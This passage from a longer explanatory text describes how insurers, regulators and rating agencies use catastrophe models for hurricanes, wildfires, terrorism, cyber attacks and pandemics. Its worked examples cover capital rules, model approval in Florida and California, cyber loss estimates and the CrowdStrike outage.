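The exceedance curve is better than a scenario for setting a premium or comparing the value of two reinsurance contracts, provided that the event frequencies have some support in data. A scenario is better for setting a limit on losses from one event when the frequencies are mostly guesswork. It can also reveal connections that a model omits. Before the Thai floods of 2011, an insurer could have imagined the industrial estates north of Bangkok under water and asked which of its customers would run out of parts. This required no flood model, but it depended on someone thinking of the question.

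In their plans for 2027, Lloyd's syndicates use exceedance curves to forecast their 1-in-30-year losses from American windstorms, North American earthquakes and natural disasters worldwide. They use fixed scenarios for marine accidents, terrorism, aircraft collisions, liability and cyber attacks. Lloyd's is also developing scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit crisis, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026).

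Lloyd's also tests the curves. Syndicates must recalculate their results with losses 25% higher for their most important natural peril and region other than American windstorms, which have a separate test. Another guideline limits a syndicate's 1-in-500-year claims to 135% of its 1-in-200-year claims, so that losses do not rise too steeply just beyond the level for which it holds capital. Insurer B would pass this test because its loss is $100 million at both return periods and jumps to $500 million only at 1,000 years. A fixed scenario in which the storm hits the city would reveal the larger loss.

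The Treasury has begun to add probabilities to its work on cyber attacks. In one analysis, it used a commercial model to run 10,000 simulations of a ransomware attack on an email provider, with policies based on those of 23 small insurers. The average annual loss was $20.5 million, and the yearly loss rose from $51.6 million at a return period of 20 years to more than $1.7 billion at 1,000 years. Insurers could use these results to set premiums, which they can't do with the Ashburn estimate. But the 1,000-year figure depends on attack frequencies that nobody has been able to check against a long record, while the Ashburn estimate doesn't require a frequency.

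## Putting model results into rates, credit ratings and capital rules

Most official decisions about insurers use figures from catastrophe models, though Lloyd's can limit a syndicate's losses with fixed scenarios. A regulator judging a home insurance rate looks mainly at the average annual loss. Rating agencies and solvency supervisors look at losses with return periods of 100 years or more, because they want to know whether the insurer would survive a very bad year. A private firm's program usually produces these figures, so someone has to decide whether to trust it.

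### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida does not allow home insurance rates to be excessive or inadequate. In 1995, when insurers and officials disagreed about what catastrophe models could prove, the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to settle such disputes. The Commission adopted its first standards in June 1996 and accepted AIR's model under them. EQECAT's and RMS's models met the 1997 standards.

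The Florida Statutes section *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* gives the Commission 12 members. They include the state's insurance consumer advocate, its emergency management director, an actuary from the insurance regulator and the head of Citizens, the state-run insurer for people who can't find cover elsewhere. The state's chief financial officer appoints five more: an insurance company actuary and four university experts in meteorology, statistics, computer design and insurance finance. According to the Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), all five seats were vacant in November 2025. The Commission, which votes on hurricane models, therefore had no expert in meteorology or statistics.

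The Commission relies on a Professional Team of 11 outside specialists, including three meteorologists and two statisticians, who inspect each model at the modelling firm's offices. The team spent four days with Verisk in March 2025 and held another session in April. It reports to the Commission but does not vote.

The standards fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. A firm must show, for example, that its model reproduces known hurricane losses and that its results respond sensibly to changes in the inputs. The Commission votes on each group at least once, and a model must meet every standard. Six models met the 2023 standards: those of Cotality (formerly CoreLogic), Impact Forecasting, Karen Clark & Company, Moody's and Verisk, and the state's public model. The Commission last accepted ARA's model under the 2021 standards. It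 revises the standards every two years and plans to vote on models under the 2025 version between May and July 2027.

An insurer that applies for a rate must use an accepted model for its hurricane losses and may not adjust the results. It can't use a house view, even if it relies on one to run its business. The law expressly allows insurers to submit a straight average of several models for home flood insurance, but it has no such provision for hurricanes.

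The main figure in a rate application is the loss cost, the average annual loss per $1,000 of insured value. A loss cost of $4.25 on a house insured for $300,000 adds $1,275 a year to the premium before expenses and the cost of capital. Insurers can also use probable maximum losses from an accepted model to help estimate how much capital and reinsurance they need. The insurance regulator still decides whether to approve the rate.

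### Trade secrets, the public model and the state fund

Anyone can read the documents that modelling firms submit, which describe each model's methods and include its estimates for particular storms and its loss costs for every ZIP code. Heitfield praises this as a high level of transparency. But the firms refused to reveal their trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could listen. Since 2005 the law has let the Commission discuss these secrets in closed session. The Commission can't vote in these sessions, and a 2010 law requires it to record them but keeps the recordings confidential.

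St. John objected that only one outside agency scrutinized the models, and that it was sworn to keep most of what it saw secret. Outsiders can compare the models' results and read general descriptions of how they work, but they can't run a commercial model or check its trade-secret assumptions.

The public model, built by researchers at Florida International University, gives the regulator an estimate that doesn't come from a firm selling models to insurers. The regulator uses it when reviewing rates. *The Prediction Racket* (Weinkle, 2013), a doctoral thesis on how Florida governs hurricane risk, reports that the legislature also made it the minimum benchmark for Citizens' rates. If the public model gives a lower loss than an insurer's chosen model, the regulator has a reason to ask questions, but the difference alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

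The state also uses model results when it sells reinsurance. The legislature set up the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, and home insurers must buy cover from it. Each insurer chooses whether the fund pays 45%, 75% or 90% of its hurricane losses above a retention, up to a limit. With a $100 million retention and 90% cover, an insurer with $300 million of losses would recover $180 million. The law requires the fund to base its premiums on methods the Commission has accepted, "to the extent feasible". Higher modelled losses raise the fund's premiums, which insurers pass on to homeowners.

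The fund's chief operating officer sits on the Commission, and the fund pays the Commission's costs. The head of Citizens also votes on models that affect the rates Citizens can charge. The law requires the Commission to act independently, but some of its members run organisations with a direct interest in the results.

### California's wildfire models

California was the last state to let insurers use catastrophe models in setting overall rates, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025). Until December 2024, insurers there had to justify their overall rates with historical losses, and could use wildfire models only to decide how much more one customer should pay than another. Ricardo Lara, the Commissioner at the time, then changed the rules to allow models for overall rates too.

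In return, an insurer must choose one of three commitments, as CalMatters' *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026) explains. It can hold a market share in high-risk areas of at least 85% of its statewide share, so a company with 10% of the state's market would need at least 8.5% in those areas. The other two options are to increase its policies there by 5% or to grow by 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort.

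The Department's Model Advisor, Kara Voss, reviews the models. Her review of Verisk's model took five months and included 13 meetings with the firm and public participants, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). She tested how modelled losses responded to changes in vegetation, buildings and policy terms. Her approval lasts four years unless Verisk makes a substantive change to the model. She approved models from Karen Clark & Company and Moody's soon afterwards.

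The review could also end without approval. Voss stopped examining version 22.1 of Cotality's model after seeing a demonstration and starting to review its hazard component. Cotality applied with a newer version in November 2025, and *Third time lucky?* (Intelligent Insurer, August 2026) reported that the firm was making another attempt.

California keeps the model information it requires confidential until an insurer uses the model in a rate application, when the information becomes public. Torres (2025), in *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models*, noted that the methods of all three approved models were still unpublished. The state also plans a public wildfire model. The governor signed a law for it in 2025, and in March 2026 the Department of Insurance began looking for a university to lead the work.

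The effect on the supply of insurance is disputed. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that took part in the review of Verisk's model, counted 12,189 new policies that insurers had promised since January 2025. Over the same period, insurers had requested or secured $571 million in rate increases under the new rules. Only five of the ten companies seeking increases had promised to sell more policies, though some of the others said they already met the 85% requirement. The Department called the count "incomplete and premature" but had not published its own. Even if all 12,189 policies went to FAIR Plan customers, the number of FAIR Plan policies would fall by less than 2% from 697,000.

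These figures do not show whether the models are accurate, because an insurer may refuse to sell at a price that correctly reflects the risk. California may also change course again. Ding (2026) reports in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* that Lara's successor, Jane Kim, wants the state to provide wildfire insurance itself. A state insurer would still have to estimate its losses before setting a price.

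### Credit ratings

Rating agencies can't set an insurer's rates, but a poor rating makes it harder for the insurer to attract customers and raise money. AM Best introduced the current form of its capital test in 2017. The test calculates

capital score = (available capital − required capital) ÷ available capital

at confidence levels of 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.6%. These correspond to return periods of 20, 100, 200 and 250 years. Required capital includes the modelled catastrophe loss at each return period, after reinsurance, along with allowances for investment losses and other risks.

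AM Best gives its best assessment, "strongest", to insurers that score above 25% at the 250-year level. An insurer with $800 million of capital and a requirement of $560 million scores 30%. If a different catastrophe model raised the requirement to $700 million, the score would fall to 12.5% and the assessment to "very strong".

AM Best also runs a stress test that assumes a severe catastrophe has just happened. It subtracts the loss from the insurer's capital and recalculates the score. An insurer with $800 million in capital that loses $400 million might pay every claim and still have too little left for the rest of the hurricane season.

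S&P Global Ratings used a 1-in-250-year loss for catastrophes until it revised its capital test in 2023. The revised test sets an insurer's total requirement at confidence levels of 99.5%, 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99%, which correspond to return periods of 200, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 years. Estimates of catastrophe losses at the highest level are very uncertain, because a 10,000-year simulation contains on average only one year with a loss that large.

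Insurers report their modelled losses to the rating agencies, whose analysts can question or adjust them. Unlike Florida, the agencies do not license models. According to Pielke and colleagues, in the 1990s another agency, Moody's, examined a model's input data, varied its assumptions, compared it with other models and looked at the modellers' résumés. None of these checks compared modelled losses with actual ones.

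### Capital rules

American regulators have also required insurers to hold capital for modelled catastrophe losses since 2017. The charge for hurricanes and earthquakes is based on the 1-in-100-year total annual loss after reinsurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts template rules for the states, publishes a list of accepted commercial models. Its recommended adjustments also cover wildfire, according to Heitfield.

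The European Union's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. An insurer can calculate this amount with either a standard formula or its own internal model. The standard formula multiplies insured values by factors set in regulation. Suppose the windstorm factor for a country is 0.1% and an insurer covers €200 billion of property there. Leaving aside any adjustment for where in the country the property is, the formula gives a storm loss of €200 million. The insurer then calculates its losses under two scenarios. In one, a storm causes that €200 million loss and a second storm causes a loss a fifth as large. In the other, two storms cause losses of 80% and 40% of the €200 million. Both scenarios total €240 million before reinsurance, but the insurer may recover different amounts from its reinsurers in each.

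An internal model can describe the insurer's own properties more accurately, but the supervisor has to approve it. The insurer must document and test the model and show that it uses the model to run the business. These requirements still apply if the insurer buys part of the model from an outside firm, so it can't simply cite the firm's trade secrets as a reason for not meeting them.

The choice between two approved models can decide whether an insurer meets its capital requirement. Suppose an insurer has $600 million of capital. Its 1-in-100-year hurricane loss after reinsurance is $400 million under model A and $600 million under model B. The insurer also needs $300 million for all its other risks.

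The American formula combines most risks by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because they seldom all cause large losses in the same year. Model A gives a requirement of √(300² + 400²), or $500 million, and model B gives √(300² + 600²), or $671 million. Model B's hurricane loss is 50% higher than model A's, but its requirement is only 34% higher.

The table uses the same calculation for the longer return periods, assuming the $300 million for other risks stays the same. The European and AM Best calculations are more complicated in practice.

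| Test | Return period | Hurricane loss, A / B | Capital needed, model A | Capital needed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American capital rule | 100 years | $400m / $600m | $500m | $671m |
| European internal model | 200 years | $480m / $720m | $566m | $780m |
| AM Best's highest level | 250 years | $500m / $750m | $583m | $808m |

In every row, $600 million is enough capital under model A but too little under model B. If the insurer used model B, the American rule would require it to give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital, even though its policies and the hurricanes it faces would be the same with either model.

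### Approved estimates treated as facts

*The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017), by Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke, disputes that science can provide a single "true" price for hurricane risk. They argue that modellers must choose between conflicting theories, and that these choices include political judgements about how much risk society should manage. Officials then treat a dispute about who should pay as a technical question about the right estimate.

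The Commission's definitions support part of this argument. Florida law requires the Commission to judge whether models are "accurate or reliable" but defines neither word. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and a reliable one as a model that gives statistically similar results when run again, without inherent or known bias. Models A and B could both qualify, although their loss estimates differ by 50%. Heitfield found that approved models can also disagree widely about the same ZIP code. A homeowner who hears that the state has found a model accurate could easily believe that the state has confirmed the estimate for their house.

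The Commission says openly that accuracy does not mean exact agreement with known facts. It could hardly use a stricter definition for the rarest losses, since nobody can check a 1-in-100-year loss within a useful time. The inspection itself is less of a problem than using a single figure from an inspected model without the uncertainty around it.

Weinkle's thesis concludes that, without a way to judge the models' scientific quality, they serve simply as political tools in setting rates. She uses Citizens' share of Florida's premiums to gauge how willing private insurers were to cover hurricanes. The share rose from 19% in 2005 to 31% in 2006, fell to 22% by 2009 and rose to 29% by 2011. She attributes the decline in perceived insurability to conflict over the models.

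The timing gives this some support, because RMS introduced its near-term rates in 2006 and its large revision in 2011. But by 2006 Florida had just suffered two disastrous hurricane seasons, and Citizens took over many customers of the failed Poe companies. Ten years of market shares can't separate these causes.

Citizens' claims can't settle the dispute over rates either. They were more than twice its premiums in both 2004 and 2005, but only 57% of premiums from 2002 to 2011. One side could cite the two bad years to argue that rates were too low, and the other could cite the ten-year total to argue that they were high enough. A regulator still has to accept an estimate, and that estimate determines what people pay.

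### Shared errors and favourable choices

Official approval can also spread one model's mistakes. In a later essay, Weinkle writes that many other hurricane-prone states use models approved in Florida. If the Commission misses an error, insurers in several states may charge too little and hold too little capital at the same time. An insurer that doubts its model can hold more capital than the rules require, but competitors holding the minimum will have lower costs. But the industry had a similar problem before regulators required capital for modelled losses. Karen Clark told St. John that she had never seen insurers depend so heavily on one model or a few scientists.

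Insurers may also choose a model for its results. Higher modelled losses help justify a higher rate, while lower ones reduce required capital. In the example above, the insurer would prefer model B for its rates and model A for its capital. A rule requiring the same model for both would remove much of the advantage.

There is little direct evidence of how often insurers do this. Heitfield's premium data are consistent with it but do not prove it. He also cites research on the 2008 financial crisis and on Florida insurers that found companies benefited from choosing the most favourable of several credit ratings. This shows that firms respond to such incentives, but the research covers ratings rather than catastrophe models.

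Regulators can limit the choice by asking for results from several approved models. If they averaged the losses from models A and B, the insurer would need √(300² + 500²), or $583 million, under the American rule and would narrowly pass. They could also see that the insurer would fail under model B alone, and ask how it would raise another $71 million.

### The case for inspected models

Outsiders can challenge an inspected model, unlike the rules of thumb that insurers used before 1992. The Commission's questions led RMS to withdraw its near-term rates in 2007, and California ended its first review of Cotality's model without approving it. An inspection can find coding errors, poor data and implausible results, though it can't confirm how often the worst storms occur. Heitfield writes that regulators outside Florida have typically not certified or audited models themselves, so insurers there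 could rely on models that no state official had examined closely.

Better models may also make insurance easier to buy. Heitfield cites Boomhower and colleagues' (2024) study of Californian rate applications, which found that insurers with more detailed wildfire models could compete in high-risk areas. Those with coarser models charged more or withdrew because they feared attracting the riskiest properties at too low a price. This supports using detailed models to compare one house with another, but it is weaker evidence for using models to set the statewide average annual loss, which California's new rules also allow.

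Insurers also hold more capital than they did in 1992. By the end of 2004, the American property and casualty industry's capital had grown by about 80% after inflation. Models helped attract some of that capital, but investment gains and ordinary profits also contributed. The American catastrophe charge didn't cause this growth, because regulators introduced it only in 2017.

The charge still makes an insurer's capital requirement reflect its hurricane risk. Without it, the insurer in the example would need only $300 million. That is less than its 1-in-100-year hurricane loss under either model, so supervisors can conclude that it is too little even if they can't tell which model is right. The charge adds $200 million to the requirement under model A and $371 million under model B.

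## Modelling terrorism and cyber attacks

Modellers of terrorism and cyber attacks have nothing comparable to the long record of storms that all hurricane models start from, and attackers choose where and how to strike. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, identifies human intelligence and intent as the features that distinguish terrorism from other catastrophes.

Suppose terrorists are choosing between two office towers and will attack the one with the higher expected damage. An attack on tower A would do $10 billion of damage and has a 50% chance of success, while an attack on tower B would do $4 billion and has a 60% chance. The expected damage is $5 billion at A and $2.4 billion at B, so they choose A. If guards then cut the chance of success at A to 20%, the expected damage there falls to $2 billion and the terrorists switch to B. The insurer of tower B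 now faces a serious risk, although nothing about the building has changed. By contrast, fitting shutters to one house doesn't make a hurricane more likely to hit the house next door.

A rate estimated from past attacks therefore describes groups that may have disbanded and gaps in security that governments may have closed.

### Terrorism models after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, most of it for losses on a site of about 16 acres. AIR, EQECAT and RMS each released a terrorism model in 2002, according to Guy Carpenter (2014). The models followed the usual order of calculation, from an event set to damage to policy terms. AIR Worldwide (2002) explained to actuaries that the damage estimates came from engineering, and that experts estimated the frequency of attacks and their distribution among landmarks.

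AIR used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, receive anonymous feedback and can then revise their answers. According to Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003), the experts came from counter-terrorism work at the FBI, the CIA and the US Departments of Defense and Energy. They had to judge the number of attacks per year, the type of target, the weapon and the specific target. PropertyCasualty360's *Meeting Terror Risk Modeling Challenge* (2002) calls this the hardest part of building a terrorism model.

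RMS also consulted experts, but it used game theory to work out where terrorists would strike. Gordon Woo, who designed the model, assumed that al-Qaeda would look for the weapons and targets with the fewest obstacles to success. Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002) reports that the first version covered about 1,500 targets and 16 kinds of attack. For each, it calculated the effects of blast pressure, contaminants in the air and on the ground, and the closure of surrounding streets.

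By about 2013 the RMS model simulated more than 90,000 attacks, and RMS was estimating their frequency from court records. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* counts 30 major American plots that led to convictions in the decade after 2001. It assumes that the authorities are more likely to discover a plot if more people take part. For example, if each plotter independently has a 20% chance of giving the plot away, two plotters escape detection 64% of the time and ten escape 11%.

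RMS concludes that the yearly frequency of attacks on the United States is "quite narrowly bounded". Before the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, RMS counts only three major plotters whom the authorities had failed to stop. But three events in under 12 years are consistent with a true rate of between one every 19 years and one every 16 months. The foiled plots provide more data, but only if the modeller can estimate what share of plots the authorities discover. The three plotters' bombs all failed, so the modeller also has to estimate how often a bomb works.

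RMS also argues that governments respond so forcefully to a successful attack that a second one in the same year is unlikely, whereas nothing could stop four hurricanes from hitting Florida in 2004. If so, attacks don't follow the Poisson process that modellers assume for storms. But RMS's own list of plots that the British authorities failed to stop includes two on London's transport system in July 2005, two weeks apart.

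### Using the damage without the probability

The damage estimates were easier to trust, because engineers can calculate what a ten-ton truck bomb would do to a building without knowing who might attack it. They are less certain about the effects of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in several of RMS's simulated attacks the insured loss approaches the total capital of the American insurance industry.

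An insurer can use the damage calculation to decide how much cover to sell around a landmark, without estimating how often attacks will happen. The fixed terrorism scenarios of Lloyd's and the US Treasury also leave out frequency. AIR's model included separate tools for mapping concentrations of property and for calculating the loss from a chosen attack. At the launch of RMS's model, its chief executive, Hemant Shah, advised insurers to track their exposure location by location "first and foremost".

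The frequencies mattered more for pricing, and insurers' doubts about them discouraged investment. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005), a paper for Congress, said that the less confident insurers were in the evaluation of the risk, the more they would hesitate to commit capital.

RMS says that its measure of uncertainty for terrorism, the coefficient of variation, is almost six times the average annual loss. This seems to mean that the standard deviation of annual losses is almost six times their average. A high ratio shows that losses are rare and large, but it does not measure how uncertain the rate is. The reinsurance layer above $15 billion in the earlier pricing example had a ratio of nine, even though the example treated every rate as known.

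### The federal backstop

After September 2001, many property owners couldn't buy terrorism cover. As a result, the rating agency Fitch downgraded more than $4 billion of securities backed by commercial mortgages. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover with commercial property policies and committed the government to paying most of the cost of a very large attack.

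Under the terms in force in 2013, each insurer paid a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant business. The government paid 85% of any loss above that, and the programme covered up to $100 billion in total. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $1 billion loss would therefore pay the first $200 million and 15% of the remaining $800 million, or $320 million. If the loss doubled to $2 billion, the insurer's share would rise by only $150 million.

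The law let insurers return to the market without agreeing on how often attacks would happen, because they could limit their largest losses by limiting exposure and leave most of the rest to the government. By 2013, more than 60% of American businesses that were offered the cover were buying it. Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer ACE, said then that his company would stop offering it if Congress let the law expire, and that the income from it was "a rounding error". RMS had been selling a terrorism model for over ten years by then, so a model was not enough to keep ACE in the market without the law. Congress has since renewed the programme.

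### How cyber losses accumulate

An insurer can reduce its potential terrorism losses by covering fewer buildings on one street, but spreading policies geographically does little to reduce cyber losses, because a bakery in Ohio and a law firm in Munich may depend on the same cloud provider. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, warns that one cyber incident could also produce claims under several kinds of policy, including ordinary property and liability cover.

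Cyber modellers build their event sets from the providers and software that companies share. They estimate which companies use which ones, then simulate events such as a long cloud outage or malware that exploits a flaw in a common program. For each event, the model estimates the footprint (the share of companies affected), how long those companies would be unable to work and how much income they would lose. It then applies the policy terms.

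The footprint of an outage has a large effect on the modelled loss. Suppose 300 of an insurer's policyholders use one cloud provider, spread evenly over its five regions, and each would claim $1 million after a long outage. The insurer would lose $300 million if the whole provider failed, but only $60 million if one region did. Engineers can disagree about whether a failure could spread between regions, and there are few past outages to settle the question.

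### Comparing the vendors

RMS (2019) describes the first public comparison of several firms' cyber models, which used 46 American companies. The highest estimate of the 100-year loss was 4.1 times the lowest, and the ratio rose to 6.7 at 10,000 years, even after the organisers excluded an outlier. Some of the disagreement came from basic data. For one company, the modellers' revenue estimates ranged from $750 million to $75 billion.

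In *Behind the Firewall* (2025), the broker Guy Carpenter ran three vendors' models on a portfolio representing the whole cyber insurance market, with $16.6 billion of premiums in 2024.

| Insured loss | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50-year, worldwide | $24.9bn | $9.3bn | $6.7bn | 3.7 |
| 1-in-200-year, worldwide | $45.6bn | $24.1bn | $20.1bn | 2.3 |
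| 1-in-50-year, Asia-Pacific | $5.6bn | $1.0bn | $1.9bn | 5.6 |

For comparison, the highest estimate of Florida's 100-year hurricane loss was only 1.3 times the lowest. Guy Carpenter attributes the gap between the cyber models mainly to different footprints and partly to different frequencies. The vendors roughly agreed about data theft, which has many precedents and therefore claims that can be used to correct the models. They disagreed most about cloud failures, which have few precedents.

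Guy Carpenter's previous study had put the 200-year loss between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion. Both ends of the range were about a third higher in the newer study, although no cyber catastrophe had happened in between. Companies had bought more cover, and all three vendors had revised their models. The broker calls the models "untested" on large catastrophes.

The models may also be too pessimistic. In *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, Johansmeyer (2024) cites his own count of only 16 systemic cyber events since 1999, which caused about $260 billion in inflation-adjusted economic losses, an average of $16 billion each. He also cites a Lloyd's analysis that estimates insurance would cover 7% to 13% of the loss from a major event. At that share, the average insured loss would be $1 billion to $2 billion. But companies now depend more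 on shared technology and buy more insurance, so these events can't rule out a $20 billion loss.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled or delayed thousands of flights. Within two weeks, several firms had published loss estimates. CyberCube released its range on 25 July. *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reports the estimate by Coalition, a cyber insurer. *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (Insurance Journal, 2024) includes the estimate by Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages. *A Closer Look* (Guy Carpenter, 2024) gives ranges from Guy Carpenter, a broker, and from Cyence.

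| Firm | First estimate | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $400m–1.5bn | standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Parametrix | $540m–1.08bn | insured losses of Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft |
| Coalition | up to $960m, possibly under $300m | American cyber policyholders |
| Guy Carpenter | $300m–1bn | cyber insurance worldwide |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1–3bn | economic losses |

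The ranges for insured losses overlap, but they do not all measure the same thing. The estimates of economic losses conflict more clearly. Parametrix put direct losses for the Fortune 500 alone at $5.4 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is well above Cyence's highest figure.

The later evidence is mostly qualitative. Artemis reported that Property Claim Services had classed the outage as a cyber catastrophe and begun collecting insurers' figures. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the outage's financial effect had been negligible. That fits the lower ends of the firms' ranges better than the upper ends, but nobody can tell which firm came closest without an industry total.

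The outage was an accident, but some vendors had modelled only deliberate attacks, so their event sets contained nothing like it. Guy Carpenter had to adjust the most similar simulated events, changing the software affected, the footprint and the duration. It also removed the costs of ransom, investigation and data recovery, because no one had broken in.

Fast repairs kept insured losses down. Guy Carpenter reports that 90% of systems were working again within 12 hours, and cyber policies usually cover lost income only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. The broker estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion. Even that is far below the $20 billion to $46 billion that models estimate for a 1-in-200-year loss, so the outage is a weak test of the models.

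The outage does give some evidence about smaller losses. CyberCube thought it might be the largest insured loss in 20 years of standalone cyber cover, yet gave it a return period of only two to six years. Both can be true because the market has grown so fast. At the 23% annual growth Guy Carpenter found among its clients, premiums would increase eightfold in ten years, so an equally severe outage in 2014 would have cost insurers far less. An attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit had caused an estimated $500 million of insured losses 14 months earlier, which supports a short return period for losses of that size.

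### Selling cover with weak models

Insurers have dealt with the uncertainty mainly by restricting what they cover. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of public infrastructure such as the power grid. Many set lower limits for particular losses, and some European policies cover a cloud failure only if the policy names the provider. These terms reduce the potential loss without requiring insurers to estimate its probability, but insurers may have to enforce them in court. To use a war exclusion, an insurer may need to prove that a state was behind an attack even though the attackers tried to hide their identity.

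Insurers have also passed some of the risk to investors. The insurer Beazley sponsored several private cyber catastrophe bonds, called Cairney, in 2023. Three more easily traded bonds, Long Walk Re, PoleStar Re and East Lane Re VII, followed by the end of that year. Johansmeyer reports that cyber cover from such investors exceeded $1 billion at one point in 2023, but that their distrust of the models still held the market back.

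Vendors' models give very different probabilities for the same cyber loss. Suppose a catastrophe bond's investors lose their principal if worldwide cyber losses reach $24 billion in a year. The yearly chance is about 0.5% in Cyence's model, less in Moody's and slightly more than 2% in CyberCube's. The average spread on catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.29 times the expected loss. At that multiple, the bond's spread would be about 1.1% using Cyence's estimate and at least 4.6% using CyberCube's. Investors can still buy the bond without deciding which estimate is right if they keep their holding small.

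### Recent claims and AI-assisted attacks

Recent evidence on the frequency of claims is mixed. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the body that coordinates American state regulators, shows that claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, while the number of policies barely changed. But Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* reports that the insurer's claims were about as frequent in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier.

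Two cyber attacks in 2025 showed how losses spread between companies. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes how one stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in August and harmed businesses throughout Britain. The other disabled MUSE, software shared by several European airports. A source quoted by S&P Global (2025) described the MUSE attack as the kind of event reinsurers watch closely, because one supplier's failure can cause modest claims at dozens of insurers.

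Cyber reinsurance prices nevertheless fell 32% at the January 2026 renewal, the steepest drop on record, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. The reinsurance broker Howden Re (2026) attributes low prices in the cyber market to surplus capital, so the fall is poor evidence that the risk had declined.

AI-assisted attacks make past frequencies even less reliable. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, discusses Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic initially restricted to a small group of technology companies because it could find and exploit software flaws so quickly. The article argues that attackers with such tools could exploit the same flaw at many companies before anyone repaired it, and predicts higher premiums and more exclusions. Attacks would then be more frequent and have larger footprints. But defenders can use the same tools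 to find flaws first, and the article does not estimate how much faster either side will become.

If AI made every event in the models four times as frequent, the old 1-in-200-year loss would become roughly the new 1-in-50-year loss. According to Guy Carpenter's figures, the 1-in-50-year loss in Cyence's model would then rise from $9.3 billion to $24.1 billion, slightly below the $24.9 billion that CyberCube had estimated before Claude Mythos existed.

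## Modelling pandemics before COVID-19 and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Modellers can learn more from past outbreaks than from past cyber attacks, because viruses do not choose their targets as hackers do. But severe pandemics are rare. Influenza caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2019 (in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), or about one every 26 years. If they arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the return period runs from about 10 to 94 years. The cost of a pandemic also depends on how governments and the public react. The models that insurers could buy by 2019 estimated how many insured people would die, but left out most of the claims that arose when governments closed businesses in 2020.

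### From outbreak to life insurance claim

RMS, now Moody's RMS, says it released its first infectious disease model in 2006. In 2013, AIR released a flu model with more than 18,000 simulated events, according to Insurance Journal. AIR Worldwide's *AIR Pandemic Model* describes a later version with 500,000 simulated years and nearly a million events, which also covered coronaviruses, cholera and filoviruses such as Ebola. Metabiota, a younger company, specialised in epidemics. Life insurers were the main users of these models, because a pandemic can kill many of their policyholders in a single year.

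For each event, AIR's model selects a pathogen and a starting place, and it generates more outbreaks in regions where more animals carry the disease. It then simulates how people infect each other locally and how travellers carry the infection abroad. A diagram in AIR Worldwide's *Going Viral* (2016) also shows vaccines, antiviral drugs, travel restrictions and containment as inputs. The model applies death rates by age and sex, and insurers enter the benefits they would owe.

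Small differences in transmission have a large effect. If ten people are infected and each case leads to two more, the tenth round of infections has 10,240 new cases. At 1.8 more per case, it has about 3,570. A modeller therefore has to predict how quickly people will change their behaviour, and past flu pandemics are only a rough guide to that.

In 2016, AIR Worldwide published one of its simulated events, a flu pandemic that starts in southern Russia and lasts 17 months. It makes 2.6 billion people ill and kills nearly 23 million. Life insurers lose $76.2 billion. AIR calls this a global figure, but it is the sum for only seven countries. The United States accounts for $33.8 billion of the loss and 293,000 of the deaths, or about $115,000 per death. AIR estimated that a loss of this size has a return period of about 100 years.

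The example gives a rough idea of how AIR's model would have ranked COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, two-thirds of the example's figure, which suggests a return period below 100 years. But the United States had recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths by mid-2022, over three times AIR's US figure. An American life insurer could therefore have concluded that the pandemic was worse than the 1-in-100-year event, while a Japanese one concluded that it was milder.

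### The claims that the models left out

In AIR's model, travel restrictions and containment reduce a life insurer's losses by slowing the disease, but these restrictions caused the losses of companies that insured concerts and restaurants. AIR had warned its users that the model omitted event cancellation, travel, liability and medical malpractice. It had also written that fear of infection would cause economic damage far greater than insurers' losses.

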